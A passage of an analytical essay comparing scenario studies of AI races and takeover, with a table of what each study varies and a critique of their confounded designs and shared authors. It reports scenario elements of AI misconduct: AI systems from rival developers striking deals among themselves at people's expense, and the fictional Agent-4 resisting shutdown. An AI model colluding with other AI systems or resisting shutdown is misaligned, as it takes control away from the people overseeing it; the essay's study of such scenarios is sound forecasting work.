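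The author expects much the same dynamics if the story took place in 2030 or 2035, because he thinks the speed of takeoff matters more than the date. But the agreement in his ending works only because people had already invested in ways to check what computer chips are doing. A world that reached the same capability earlier would have had less time to develop those methods, so the date may matter more than he expects.

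### The studies side by side

| Study | What it holds fixed | Number of projects | What else changes | Dangerous scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavel and colleagues | AGI, without a date, though some stories go further | One or several, counting countries in some cases and companies in others | Cost of AGI, balance of attack and defence, alignment | Some in both rows |
| Centre for Future Generations | Only the starting date | At least two in every story | Speed of progress, alignment, relations between the United States and China | At least one ending of each scenario |
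| Barnett and Scher | Neither | One in the national project, several under light regulation | American aims and international relations | All except the halt |
| Sullivan and Feldman, in Kritik Bakis | Whether superintelligence is achievable, without a date | A choice within some worlds | Ease of copying and China's strategy | Highest stakes where superintelligence is achievable |
| AI Futures Project, both stories | The timeline and, roughly, capability | Several in both, with a shorter lead in the second | Agent-4's resistance, alignment, government competence, persuasion | Both stories, with extinction in one ending of *AI 2027* |

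No study in the table compares one project with several that reach the same capability on a different date, and then separates the effect of the date from the effect of the number of projects. Most studies also change the technology or the politics when they change the number of developers. Scenario writers choose the endings, often to give policymakers a range of problems to think about, so the share of stories that end badly is not an estimate of risk.

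Agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the same people worked on them. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Davidson and a RAND researcher all advised the Centre for Future Generations, and one of the centre's authors commented on the four-way race. In three of the studies, AI systems from different developers make a deal among themselves at people's expense. If such deals are realistic, they weaken the argument that several projects would keep one another's systems in check. But the idea may have spread from one group of writers to the next. The four-way race's author says he borrowed *AI 2027*'s idea of a jointly designed AI that enforces the deal.

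The AI Futures Project's comparison would be considerably more informative with two more stories, one in which OpenBrain has a long lead and Agent-4 resists being shut down, and one in which rivals are a month behind and Agent-4 accepts the shutdown. If the other three assumptions stayed the same in all four stories, with *AI 2027* or its successor adjusted to match, readers could see what the authors think close competition does when Agent-4 resists and when it accepts. Testing the effect of the number of projects would take another pair of stories, one in which the government merges the companies in January 2027 and one in which it leaves them separate.
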